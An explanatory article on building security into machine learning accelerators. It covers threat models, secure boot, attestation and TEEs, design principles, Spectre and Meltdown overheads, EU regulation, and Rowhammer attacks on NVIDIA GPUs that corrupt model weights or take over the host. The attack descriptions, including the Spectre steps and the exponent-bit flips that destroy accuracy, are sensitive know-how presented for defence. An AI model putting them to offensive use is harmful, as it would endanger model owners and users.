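# Building security into machine learning hardware from the start

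## What is inside a machine learning system's hardware, and what needs protecting?

Machine learning hardware consists of the chips, memory and connections that run learned models. A model, usually a neural network, consists mostly of numbers called *weights*, which its developer obtains by training it on large amounts of data. Using the trained model to answer a request is called *inference*. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that most runs on an *accelerator*, a specialised chip or part of a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), a tensor processing unit (TPU), or the neural processing unit (NPU) in a phone. The *host*, which is the ordinary processor (CPU) with its operating system and drivers, sends work to the accelerator.

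Lee (2024), in *Towards Secure Machine Learning Acceleration*, observes that engineers conventionally design machine learning chips for speed, low energy use and small area, and understand their security much less well. Building security in from the start means making protection one of the design goals before the chip is manufactured. The alternative is to add it afterwards, in firmware, drivers and the machines around the chip. Both approaches depend on knowing where the valuable data is and who could gain access to it.

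### One request, from application to chip and back

Suppose a hospital's application sends a scan to a model on an NVIDIA GPU. In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced how such work reaches the GPU. They modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to pause a program each time it submitted work and copy out the commands.

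The application calls CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, which runs on top of a two-part driver. The user-space part translates each call into hardware commands, while the kernel part, which has the operating system's privileges, handles jobs such as mapping memory. The user-space driver writes its commands into a buffer, adds the buffer's address and length to a queue, and then writes to a *doorbell*, a register on the GPU that signals new work. That last write crosses PCIe, the interconnect between CPU and GPU, and bypasses the kernel for speed. The kernel driver maps the doorbell beforehand and takes no part in individual submissions.

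On the GPU, a front-end unit fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and sends them to the right engine. Copy engines move data, such as the scan, from host memory into the GPU's own memory. Compute commands reach the streaming multiprocessors, which contain the registers, arithmetic units, shared memory and first-level cache, according to *VUDA* (2026), a paper on sharing NVIDIA GPUs between graphics and computation. The chip also runs its own firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) identifies several small built-in processors on the H100, a data-centre GPU, including one that handles initialisation and resource management.

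A large model does not fit on the chip, so its weights and intermediate results stay in outside memory. The accelerator loads one *tile* at a time. A tile is the piece of a tensor (an array of numbers) that the accelerator moves in a single step. It holds the tile in on-chip buffers, multiplies and adds, and writes the results back to outside memory. After the last layer finishes, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed address. Software on the host waits for that value and then collects the answer.

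### The assets

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties to such a request. The model owner has the weights and the architecture (the layout of the mathematical operations), the data owner, here the hospital, has the inputs and outputs, and the service provider has the machines. The model owner and the data owner each want to keep what they have secret from the other parties, but the machine must hold both the model and the scan in readable form to do the computation. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but according to the guide it is still too immature for inference at this scale.

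Security engineers sort possible harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partner institutions, applies that scheme to accelerators.

Weights need confidentiality because anyone who obtains them can run a working copy of the model. They also need integrity, because corrupted weights make the model give wrong answers. The damage persists on an inference machine, where nothing routinely rewrites the weights, but training hardware keeps updating them and can often recover.

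Protecting inputs and outputs matters more to the user than to the developer. In medical imaging, leaking either the scan or the model's output exposes a patient's medical information, even if the output is only the category the model assigned. Tampering with either can cause a false diagnosis, and even small, well-chosen changes to an input can dramatically alter a network's prediction.

In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the code that loads and runs the model is usually not secret, and all parties should be able to audit it. It still needs strong protection against tampering, because it can decrypt everything, and an altered version could send the weights or the scan elsewhere.

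Availability is harder to divide up, because the user sees much the same problem whether weights fail to load, an input never reaches the chip, an output arrives late or a program hangs. In a self-driving car, a late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. Hardware protections often don't protect availability. For example, Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential computing, which is designed to keep data secret from the host, offers no defence against an operator who stops the service.

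### Why anyone would pay to steal weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, makes the fullest argument that weights deserve expensive protection. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

A model's weights are the product of everything spent on making it, and running a stolen copy costs far less. To reproduce the weights, a rival needs the computing power, the training data and the algorithmic improvements. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of inference at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024. At that price, GPT-4's training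 bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also escapes the developer's limits on the model's use and any monitoring of it, which is why RAND treats theft as a possible matter of national security as well as a commercial loss.

RAND lists 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, in nine categories, and most have already been seen in real attacks on other targets. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker a system should withstand, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. At that level, the critical protections have to be in hardware, because RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though RAND judged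 it not ready for production in mid-2024. SL5 was not yet achievable, and for it RAND recommended developing a new kind of device that would hold weights securely and expose only a narrow interface for inference.

This argument has limits. RAND studied theft, not sabotage. Its list of attacks also includes bribery, extortion and armed break-ins, and it warns that defending against one category does not protect against the others, so even a perfect chip would leave many routes open. Weights are also not the only secret worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, covers the know-how behind the models, which sits in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Weights are better suited to protection in hardware because they are a discrete digital object that a company can gather onto a few guarded machines.

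### Attackers, in order of reach

A *threat model* is a statement of what designers assume an attacker can do and which attacks they do not try to stop. When people disagree about whether a chip is "secure", they are often disagreeing about its threat model. Five types of attacker recur in the literature, each needing deeper access than the one before.

A fellow tenant who rents time on the same machine can run code to look for a *side channel*, through which information leaks via power use, timing, radiation or memory traffic instead of the intended output. Shared caches and software power meters can both expose such leaks. The tenant may also try *Rowhammer*, which flips bits in one row of memory by repeatedly accessing the neighbouring rows, without physical access to the machine.

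A hostile host operator, or an intruder who has gained the same access, controls the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among its tenants. On an unprotected system, this attacker has little need to attack the accelerator, because the host handles the data first and an administrator can read it there. Gu and colleagues assume this attacker can replace the GPU's firmware, reassign the GPU from one tenant to another, and intercept PCIe traffic.

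An attacker with tools and access to the circuit board can target the memory chips or the bus that connects them to the accelerator. Memory keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off, longer if it is cold, so an attacker can remove a module and read it in another machine. A probe on the bus reveals both data and addresses, and the addresses remain visible even when the data is encrypted. How feasible these attacks are depends on how the memory is packaged. Some GPUs, including the H100, have memory in the same package as the processor, so some threat models treat that memory as safe. That assumption does not apply to the many consumer GPUs and small accelerators that use separate memory chips.

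Someone who attacks the accelerator chip itself can record its power draw or electromagnetic radiation, or disturb its clock and supply voltage until it miscalculates. An attacker with a laboratory can also open the package, place probes on internal wires, or strip the chip layer by layer and photograph the circuit. Gu and colleagues treat opening the package as out of scope for NVIDIA's scheme because they consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

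An attacker who alters a chip's design or manufacture has the greatest reach, because every other protection depends on the factory having made the chip as designed. A *hardware trojan* is a hidden circuit that leaks data, corrupts results or drains a battery. It can lie dormant until a rare input triggers it, which lets it pass ordinary factory tests. Lee and colleagues see this risk growing as chip designers buy circuit blocks from third parties and outsource fabrication to foundries.

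The order is only rough. Measuring power once required physical access to the hardware, but researchers have since done it from software. On shared reprogrammable chips in the cloud, one customer's circuit has disturbed the power supply of another's.

### Root of trust, secure boot, attestation, TEE, trusted computing base

A *root of trust* is a small piece of hardware with keys fixed at manufacture, and every later security check starts from it. In the H100, it includes a unique device key burned into fuses on the silicon. Gu and colleagues report that only one security processor can access this key.

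*Secure boot* extends that trust to software. Each boot stage checks the maker's signature on the next stage before running it, so altered firmware should never start. On the H100, a security processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on the resource-management firmware before launching it.

In *attestation*, a chip sends a remote party a signed report proving what the chip is and what software it has loaded. The signing key traces back to the root of trust. A model owner can keep the weights encrypted and have a key server release the decryption key only to a machine whose report passes its checks.

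A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine. The rest of the machine, including its operator's software, should not be able to read or alter the code and data inside. Debugging features are turned off in a TEE because a breakpoint or memory dump would expose its contents. Anthropic says it wants inference to run in TEEs to protect the model's weights and to prove to users that their data stays private.

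The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. "Trusted" here means only that a fault in the component would break the protection, so designers try to keep the base small. For an H100 GPU, the base extends beyond the GPU itself to a *confidential virtual machine* on the host, which is a virtual machine that runs inside a TEE with its memory encrypted so that the host can't read it. This virtual machine holds the data before the GPU does and configures the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it can also defeat the GPU's protection.

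### How accelerators differ from CPUs

Most of these ideas came from work on CPUs and cryptographic chips. Lee and colleagues list five ways in which accelerators for neural-network inference differ, and conclude that the differences often make attacks harder. Only the last three comparisons are with cryptographic chips, which are small and guard a short key.

Accelerators move data in a predetermined pattern, without conditional branches. On a simple processor, an operation may take longer for some values than for others, so an attacker can infer the value from the delay. An accelerator with dedicated circuits takes the same number of cycles each time, so timing reveals little beyond how long a whole layer took. But the same regularity helps an attacker who is watching the memory bus. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so a block of addresses that is first written and then read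 marks the boundary between layers. An attacker who finds enough of these boundaries can reconstruct the model's architecture. However, predictable traffic can also be encrypted and checked with less overhead.

Heavy parallelism more clearly helps the defender. Many arithmetic units work on different numbers at once, so a power or radiation probe picks up their combined signal. Separating that signal into its parts is especially hard for someone who does not know how the chip schedules its work.

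A model is also a much larger secret than a cryptographic key, which has 128 or 256 bits. RAND estimates that frontier models run to terabytes, and a single terabyte is about 30 billion times as long as a 256-bit key. This again favours the defender, because recovering a whole model through a faint leak is impractical. Attackers have adapted by going after smaller targets, such as the model's architecture or the category of a user's input. Size also makes more work for the defender, since all that data needs encrypting and checking whenever it crosses to outside memory.

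Neural networks also usually tolerate a little random error, whereas one flipped bit in a cryptographic key spoils everything computed with it. This tolerance protects only against imprecise attacks. Lee and colleagues cite work in which 10 to 20 chosen bit flips reduced a network to random guessing, although selecting those bits required full knowledge of the model.

Finally, neural networks have no standard algorithm. A cryptographic chip typically runs a published cipher, so an attacker can calculate what it should be doing and compare that with what the probe records. Networks vary in architecture, numerical precision and sparsity (the pattern of zeros among the weights), and the attacker has to work these out first. This helps the defender while the details stay secret, but an attacker already has them if the model can be downloaded publicly.

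## Why build security in before the chip is made?

A chip's circuits become final at *tape-out*, when its designers send the design to the factory. The maker can still change firmware and drivers afterwards, but changing the circuits requires a new chip. Advocates of early security design argue that some protections only work if they are built into the circuits. The main objection is that designers must then guess what attackers will do years later, and they can't change that chip's circuits if they guess wrong.

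### Principles from 1975, applied to an accelerator

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information in hardware and software. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the principles were meant to reduce their number and severity. Saltzer and Schroeder described them more as warnings than as absolute rules, and said that a design that breaks one needs careful review. Five of the eight translate readily into design decisions for an accelerator.

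Most of those decisions concern *direct memory access* (DMA), which lets a device copy data to and from memory without the CPU handling each transfer. An accelerator's DMA engine fetches a model's weights in tiles. Anyone who gains control of the engine can read any memory it can reach.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. A DMA engine should therefore have access to the current job's buffers and nothing else in main memory. An IOMMU, which limits the pages a device can reach, can enforce this if each request carries a label showing where it came from. Saltzer and Schroeder expected least privilege to reduce the damage from an error and leave fewer programs to audit after a suspected misuse.

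*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. An accelerator that checks a job's addresses only at launch breaks this rule, because a later DMA transfer can use a different address. The hardware has to check each tile as it moves. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. IOMMUs do this by caching recent address translations. If the operating system delays clearing old entries, a device can briefly reach memory it no longer has the right to access.

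*Fail-safe defaults* means that access requires explicit permission. When the accelerator powers on, its DMA engine should have no access to memory until trusted firmware grants it a range. If an engineer forgets to grant a range that a job needs, the job fails and somebody notices. If access were allowed by default, an engineer could forget to block a range, and the hole could go unnoticed because everything would still work in normal use. Debug ports should also deny access by default. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describes how a debugger on an unrestricted port can halt a processor and read its memory.

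*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary users don't try forbidden things, so ordinary use doesn't expose mistakes in a protection mechanism. Someone has to inspect it line by line, which is only realistic if it is small. An address checker in front of a DMA engine might be small enough, but a GPU driver is not. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that exploited a flaw in the trusted GPU driver to gain administrator-level control of a machine, even with the IOMMU switched on.

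*Open design* means that security should depend on keys and passwords, which are easy to change and guard, and not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. An accelerator's maker would publish how secure boot and memory encryption work and keep only the keys secret, so that outsiders could review the design. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people used to military security often agreed that a mechanism should survive disclosure but still wanted to keep it secret, because secrecy makes an attack more expensive and riskier. Secrecy does help somewhat with accelerators, since a secret schedule makes power measurements harder to interpret. But Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

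NVDLA, a deep-learning accelerator whose circuit description NVIDIA has published, shows what can happen when a module's designers leave these decisions to someone else. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined the module that receives NVDLA's configuration commands. Each command is a 50-bit packet, with 16 bits for the address, 32 for the data and two for control. No bits identify the sender. The module's "ready" signal is permanently on, so the module accepts every command that arrives.

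In simulation, the team sent the module 31 requests. It forwarded 30 of them to the accelerator's internal units, including units that control DMA, without checking the sender's privileges. It also accepted the last request, which went to an unused address. Products containing NVDLA are not necessarily open to attack, and Hasan and colleagues do not claim that they are. A chip built around the module can filter commands before they reach it, but the module's safety then depends entirely on other engineers knowing to add the filter.

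### The argument for deciding early

The case for designing security in early rests on three premises. The first is that a chip's circuits cannot be changed after it is made. Hasan and colleagues suggest three repairs for NVDLA: filter commands before they reach the module, add a field to identify the sender, or hold back the "ready" signal until a command passes an authorisation check. The second and third are modest edits to a design file but impossible on a finished chip. Filtering works on a finished chip only if the designers already put a programmable filter in the right place.

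The case for building security in early is strongest for a root of trust, which checks the firmware and so can't be added later through a firmware update. *From bits to atoms* notes that without secure boot anchored in hardware, an attacker who gains access to the firmware storage can install malicious code that survives every restart.

The second premise is that security checks added late tend to sit on slow paths. On the NVIDIA GPU described earlier, submitted work bypasses the operating system's kernel. A new check in the kernel would miss that work unless engineers routed it back through the kernel, which would lose some of the speed.

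Danduri (2026), in *Speed Kills*, estimates the slowdown from a different late check. The check defends against *confused deputy* attacks, in which a malicious application gets the accelerator to perform an operation that the application itself has no right to perform. These attacks are possible because many accelerators can't distinguish kernel memory from application memory. The proposed defence validates accesses on demand and adds about 15% to running time in a simulator. *Speed Kills* calls that minimal, but it might matter to a company that sells its chips on speed.

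The third premise is that compatibility layers enlarge the trusted computing base. Customers expect their existing software to keep running when a protection is added late, so engineers write code to connect the old interface to the new protection, and that code must also be correct. For example, NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on the GPU driver inside the confidential virtual machine.

MIT engineer Maitreyi Ashok says in the university's article *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing* that adding "even a minimal amount of security after a system has been designed" is "prohibitively expensive". The article describes an accelerator that she and her colleagues designed to resist two common kinds of attack. It gives no figures for the cost of adding security late, so her claim is an experienced designer's judgement rather than a measurement.

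People have long questioned whether protection can be added to a system later. In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder mention a "spirited argument" over whether a system that began without protection should count as protected after someone has modified it. Sceptics doubted that anyone could successfully change the system's fundamental design decisions.

The first of the three premises is close to a fact, but it covers only the protections that need new circuits. The other two describe tendencies, and a clever late fix can avoid both. Together, the three premises make a good case for deciding a few things early, such as whether a request identifies its sender and what a device can reach at power-on, but they don't show that every protection should be built into the chip.

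Early design also needs tools that take account of security. In *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems*, Dave, Marchisio and colleagues (2022) describe software that searches possible accelerators for one that meets targets for delay, silicon area and energy. They propose that the library of parts the search uses should also record each part's security and reliability, and that designers should be able to set limits on both. Without a measure of security, such a search would presumably reject a protective circuit because it adds area.

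### Spectre and Meltdown as a test

CPUs are a rare case where the argument can be checked against measurements, because engineers first fixed a set of hardware flaws in software and later fixed some of them in new chips. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (2020) dates the first public disclosure of the flaws to January 2018 and traces them to features that make processors fast.

The main such feature is *speculative execution*. When a CPU has to wait for a value from memory before it can decide which way a program branches, it predicts the branch and keeps executing. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it loaded in the meantime stays in the cache, the small, fast memory close to the processor.

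*Spectre* uses that leftover data. In the first variant, the attacker finds a piece of the victim's code that checks whether an index is inside an array before reading from it. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid indexes, so the CPU learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker removes the array's length from the cache, which makes the next check slow, and supplies an index far outside the array.
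3. While the CPU waits for the length, it reads a secret value at the false index and uses that value to choose which entry of a second array to load.
4. The CPU finds the error and undoes the calculation, but the entry stays in the cache. The attacker times access to every entry, and the fast one reveals the secret.

*Meltdown* describes an attack that doesn't rely on the victim's code. On affected processors, an ordinary program could speculatively read the kernel's memory before the processor stopped the access. The software fix gives the kernel separate page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory, so the CPU has to switch tables every time a program calls the operating system.

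In *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) measured how much fixes for these attacks slowed eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. He ran Linux with its default protections, then switched them off one at a time.

The slowdown depended heavily on the type of work. In a set of tests that constantly call the operating system, the fixes slowed older Intel processors by more than 30% and the latest ones by less than 3%. This improvement came mainly because newer processors no longer had certain flaws and could skip the fixes that caused the largest slowdowns. Moving a fix into hardware did not usually make the same operation faster. In a test of JavaScript in the Firefox browser, the slowdown stayed between 15% and 25% across the generations, because even the newest processors still had the flaws responsible.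 Three compute-heavy programs that rarely call the operating system usually ran within 0.5% of their unprotected speed.

Machines were also left exposed because some fixes slowed them down too much. The fix for one Spectre variant, Speculative Store Bypass, is so slow that Linux leaves it off for most programs. Another group of attacks can leak data between two threads that share a processor core. Completely preventing this on affected processors requires turning off that sharing, but Linux keeps it on by default for speed.

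Meltdown is good evidence for building security in early. The vulnerable processors let a program use data before enforcing the permission check, which violates the principle of complete mediation. AMD's processors of the same period did not have the flaw, so a competitive chip could avoid it.

Spectre supports the argument less well. Saltzer and Schroeder warned, in another of their eight principles, that anything users share is a potential path for information, and users share caches and branch predictors. But a CPU without them would be very slow. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, concludes that Meltdown-type flaws have proved tractable, while Spectre-type flaws have resisted countermeasures. She warns that generations of processors could be slowed by layers of fixes and still be vulnerable.

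It isn't clear which of Behrens's tests an accelerator most resembles. Most of the high-overhead operating-system fixes take effect when the processor crosses a security boundary. An accelerator doing a long stretch of arithmetic resembles the compute-heavy programs, so a check once per job could add almost no overhead. But a check on every tile would run constantly, which makes the case for dedicated circuits much stronger.

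Accelerators can also have Spectre's underlying problem. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) describe timing leaks in AMX, the matrix accelerator inside some Intel CPUs. They trace the leaks to power gating, which turns off idle circuits to save energy, and stress that it is an optimisation and not a bug. A chip built exactly to its specification would therefore still leak. According to NC State University (2025), the leak can expose facts about the data used to train a model, even when that data is not stored on the machine.

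### If AI systems find flaws quickly

Relying on patches makes sense if makers can usually find a flaw, fix it and distribute the fix before many attackers can use it. AI systems may be shortening the time makers have to do this. In May 2026, The New Indian Express reported that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had identified what it called the first confirmed AI-assisted *zero-day* exploit in real attacks. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw before the maker has a fix. The security company Calif said that Anthropic's Mythos model had helped its researchers build a working exploit against macOS protections within five days. Verizon's annual data breach review found that attackers had exploited vulnerabilities in 31% of cases, which made this more common than using stolen credentials for the first time.

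None of this measures how much time AI saves an attacker. Calif's researchers were experts, and the report does not say how long they would have needed without the model. Verizon's 31% covers exploitation both with and without AI. The trend is still worrying for anyone who plans to patch later.

*Speed Kills* deals more directly with accelerators. Its tool, DeputyHunt, uses a large language model to help gather the information needed for a confused deputy attack by examining an accelerator's software and observing it as it runs. The attack was feasible on six of the seven accelerators studied, which came from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. The study estimates that the flaw affects over 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. Even if every vendor wrote a patch, it would be hard to install on that many cameras, cars and industrial machines.

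Designers can use the same kind of tool before tape-out. Hasan and colleagues analyzed NVDLA with an automated workflow based on language models, which listed the assets, wrote the tests and suggested the repairs. Designers have an advantage over outside attackers because they have the full circuit description, which attackers usually lack. Hasan and colleagues warn that language models can invent problems and properties, so engineers still have to confirm the results through simulation or formal proof.

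Faster searching for flaws also threatens built-in protections. The same newspaper report covers a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich found in AMD's server processors. It could let a malicious cloud provider read the memory of encrypted virtual machines and forge attestations. AMD was able to issue patches. If AI makes flaws easier to find, the parts of a chip that nobody can patch need to be small enough to verify thoroughly, and the rest needs to be easy to update. This weakens the case both for relying on patches alone and for putting a lot of complicated security into silicon.

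### The argument for adding protection later

Threats change after tape-out. The oldest processor in Behrens's tests came out in 2014, before researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown in late 2017. The processor's designers could have followed sounder general principles, but they could not have specified a defence against attacks nobody had described. A security feature designed in 2014 would have used silicon to defend against the attacks known at the time.

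Building a security mechanism permanently into a chip can also make its flaws permanent. According to The New Indian Express, the security company Kaspersky disclosed a flaw in the BootROM of several Qualcomm chipsets in April 2026. A BootROM holds the first code a chip runs, and manufacturers put it in read-only memory so that attackers can't alter it, which means the manufacturers can't alter it either. The flaw could expose stored data and in some cases allow full control of the device.

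New chips don't always fix flaws that their makers know about. Intel reserved a status bit to indicate that a processor is immune to Speculative Store Bypass. As of early 2022, years after the attack became public, Behrens knew of no Intel or AMD processor that set it.

A chipmaker that gives up speed for security may lose the sale to one that doesn't, and then the secure design protects nobody. Buyers can measure speed, but they can't easily measure an attack that didn't happen. According to MIT's article, Ashok's chip would make a device slightly more expensive and less energy-efficient. Customers and software makers also sometimes reject protection they already have. In January 2022, Linux stopped automatically applying the fix for Speculative Store Bypass to programs that use a certain sandboxing feature, including Firefox.

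Finally, some retrofits are cheap. Behrens gives several examples:

- L1 Terminal Fault let attackers read data from an Intel processor's cache. Operating systems can prevent it at almost no cost by changing how they write certain page-table entries, although hypervisors also need a more expensive fix.
- LazyFP exposed the contents of floating-point registers, because operating systems put off saving them when switching programs. The fix is to save them every time. On modern processors this makes some programs faster.
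- Ward, an operating system kernel that Behrens helped design, handles many requests with only the current process's data mapped into memory. There are fewer secrets within reach of speculative execution, and the kernel can skip many of the usual fixes. It removes up to half of their overhead on older processors.

Hardware additions can also have low overhead. CapChecker, for instance, checks capabilities (pointers that carry their own bounds and permissions) for accelerators that were not designed to use capabilities.

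These examples show that Ashok's "prohibitively expensive" is too strong as a general rule. They also show that people use "retrofit" both for fixes to computers already in use, such as the LazyFP fix, and for changes to an existing design that have to be made before the next chip is manufactured. CapChecker is the second kind, because it adds a circuit to an existing accelerator design. Someone who favours early design could accept that kind of retrofit.

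### Fixed primitives, updatable policy

A middle position is for hardware to provide a few small operations, or *primitives*, that software can't bypass, and for updatable firmware to control how they're used. For example, the hardware might check each request against a list of permitted memory ranges that the firmware supplies.

*Tessera* (2026), a design for accelerators that share main memory with the CPU, decrypts a model's weights only inside the NPU's on-chip memory, so it has to stop other devices from reading them there. Each memory request carries a *stream ID*, a label for the device that sent it. An IOMMU compares the label with the rules for the protected range and lets through only requests from the NPU's own DMA engine. If any other device tries to read the range, the hardware aborts the transfer. The rules come from software in TrustZone's Secure World, an area of an Arm processor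 that the ordinary operating system can't control.

This arrangement meets several of the 1975 principles. The comparison is simple enough to inspect and happens on every request, and only one device gets access. If engineers later find they have granted too much access, they can change the rules without changing the chip. But the rules can only use information that the hardware supplies. NVDLA's 50-bit packet has no label for the sender, so no firmware update could enable that module to tell senders apart.

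Some protections must still act faster than firmware can. *Tessera* also considers an attacker who interrupts the NPU after it has decrypted the weights and starts a malicious job that copies out whatever remains in the NPU's memory. To prevent this, a circuit fills the memory with zeros before the switch to the new job completes. Both the policy and the mechanism are fixed in hardware here because a delay would defeat the protection.

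The fix for Speculative Store Bypass shows the main weakness of the middle position. The processor offers a protective mode, and the operating system decides which programs get it. That flexibility let Linux change its default without new chips, but the new default gave less protection. Attackers could also change an updatable policy, so the chip needs secure boot and authenticated updates. Some part of the design must therefore always be fixed.

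The middle position is the most convincing of the three, mainly because the decisions that can't be reversed are the ones with the least to get wrong. It still depends on designers choosing the right primitives before tape-out.

### What governments now ask for

In 2023 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in other countries published guidance on making products *secure by design* and *secure by default*. They asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of relying on customers to make products safe by configuring and patching them. The guidance is voluntary and mostly concerns software, though the agencies also recommend hardware with fine-grained memory protection.

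The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Cyber Resilience Act*, covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. That appears broad enough to include most accelerators. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* describes duties that cover planning, design, development and maintenance. Manufacturers also have to handle vulnerabilities after sale, and some products that are especially important for security may need an outside assessment before they are sold.

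The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The reporting duties began first, on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. Manufacturers must now report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours (DLA Piper, 2026). The remaining duties, including security assessments for new products, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026).

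According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 is generally exempt from the design duties unless someone substantially modifies it after that date, but the reporting duty still applies. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws, but they must report an exploited flaw once they know about it. Under European Commission guidance from July 2026, this duty continues even after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, whereas the duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period.

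A chipmaker may therefore have to report a flaw in old silicon that it cannot repair. The design duties that begin in 2027 could also apply to an accelerator that reaches tape-out now, if it first goes on sale after they begin.

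## What has gone wrong in accelerators built for speed first?

The memory chips on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card that cloud companies also rent out, have a weakness that no update can repair. Between July 2025 and September 2026, researchers exploited it, first to ruin a model's answers and later to take over the computer containing the card. Three other failures stem more from designers' assumptions than from the chips themselves. They involve how accelerators handle requests, how they handle leftover data, and how data centres manage their servers.

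### Rowhammer on graphics cards

A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks, so the GDDR6 memory on these cards has to refresh every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. Opening a row to read or write it drains a little extra charge from the rows beside it. Rowhammer works by opening rows so often that a neighbouring row loses enough charge to flip a bit before its next refresh.

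The cards had two defences. GDDR6 chips contain a circuit, called *target row refresh*, that detects rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The cards also offer an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits with the data so that the GPU can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows some machine learning work by up to 10%, so it is off by default. Each access to GPU memory also takes about four times as long as on a CPU, which leaves an attacker fewer tries before the next refresh.

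*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card, the A6000. It found eight flips across four of the card's memory banks (sections of a chip that each open one row at a time). The refresh circuit could track only 16 rows per bank, so it could miss the important ones when a program used more than 16.

Eight bit flips were enough to ruin a model's accuracy. The tests used five image-recognition networks whose weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers. Five of each weight's 16 bits hold the exponent, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. One such flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%.

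That figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of a model's accuracy. Two of the four flips the team tried landed on less important bits and had almost no effect. A flip in the top exponent bit causes a large error, unlike the small random errors that neural networks tolerate.

In 2026 three teams attacked page tables instead of weights. NVIDIA's GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory as users' data, so a bit flip can also corrupt the translation of a program's addresses. The program may then gain control of its own page table and, through it, all of the GPU's memory. Some page-table entries point to the host's memory, which gives an attacker a way to reach the host. Hu, Brown and colleagues gained access to all of the host's memory this way in *GDDRHammer*, and Wan, Guo and colleagues also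 gained control of the host in *GeForge*. Both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off.

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked even with the IOMMU turned on. It could reach only the host memory that the GPU shares with its driver, but the driver used values from that memory, including message lengths, without checking them. A false length made the driver overwrite its own data in the kernel, which gave the attacker administrator rights. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used unchecked values from the GPU.

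GPUBreach also read secret cryptographic keys and language-model weights out of GPU memory. It then altered a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Running times changed by less than 7%. The weights stayed intact, so checking only the weights would not have revealed the tampering.

ECC was still supposed to stop all of this. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that it doesn't. They compared flip counts for the same card model, the A6000, with ECC off:

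| Attack | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | 16 | Model accuracy near zero |
| GeForge | 2.2 | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | 758 | Access to all host memory, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | 114,488 | Control of the host, ECC on |

Published counts vary somewhat. Hu and colleagues give an average of 129 flips per bank for their own attack. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports a total of 202 flips for GeForge on the A6000 and 1,171 on the RTX 3060, a consumer card. These differences don't affect the main finding that GPUThor produced over 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the same model of card.

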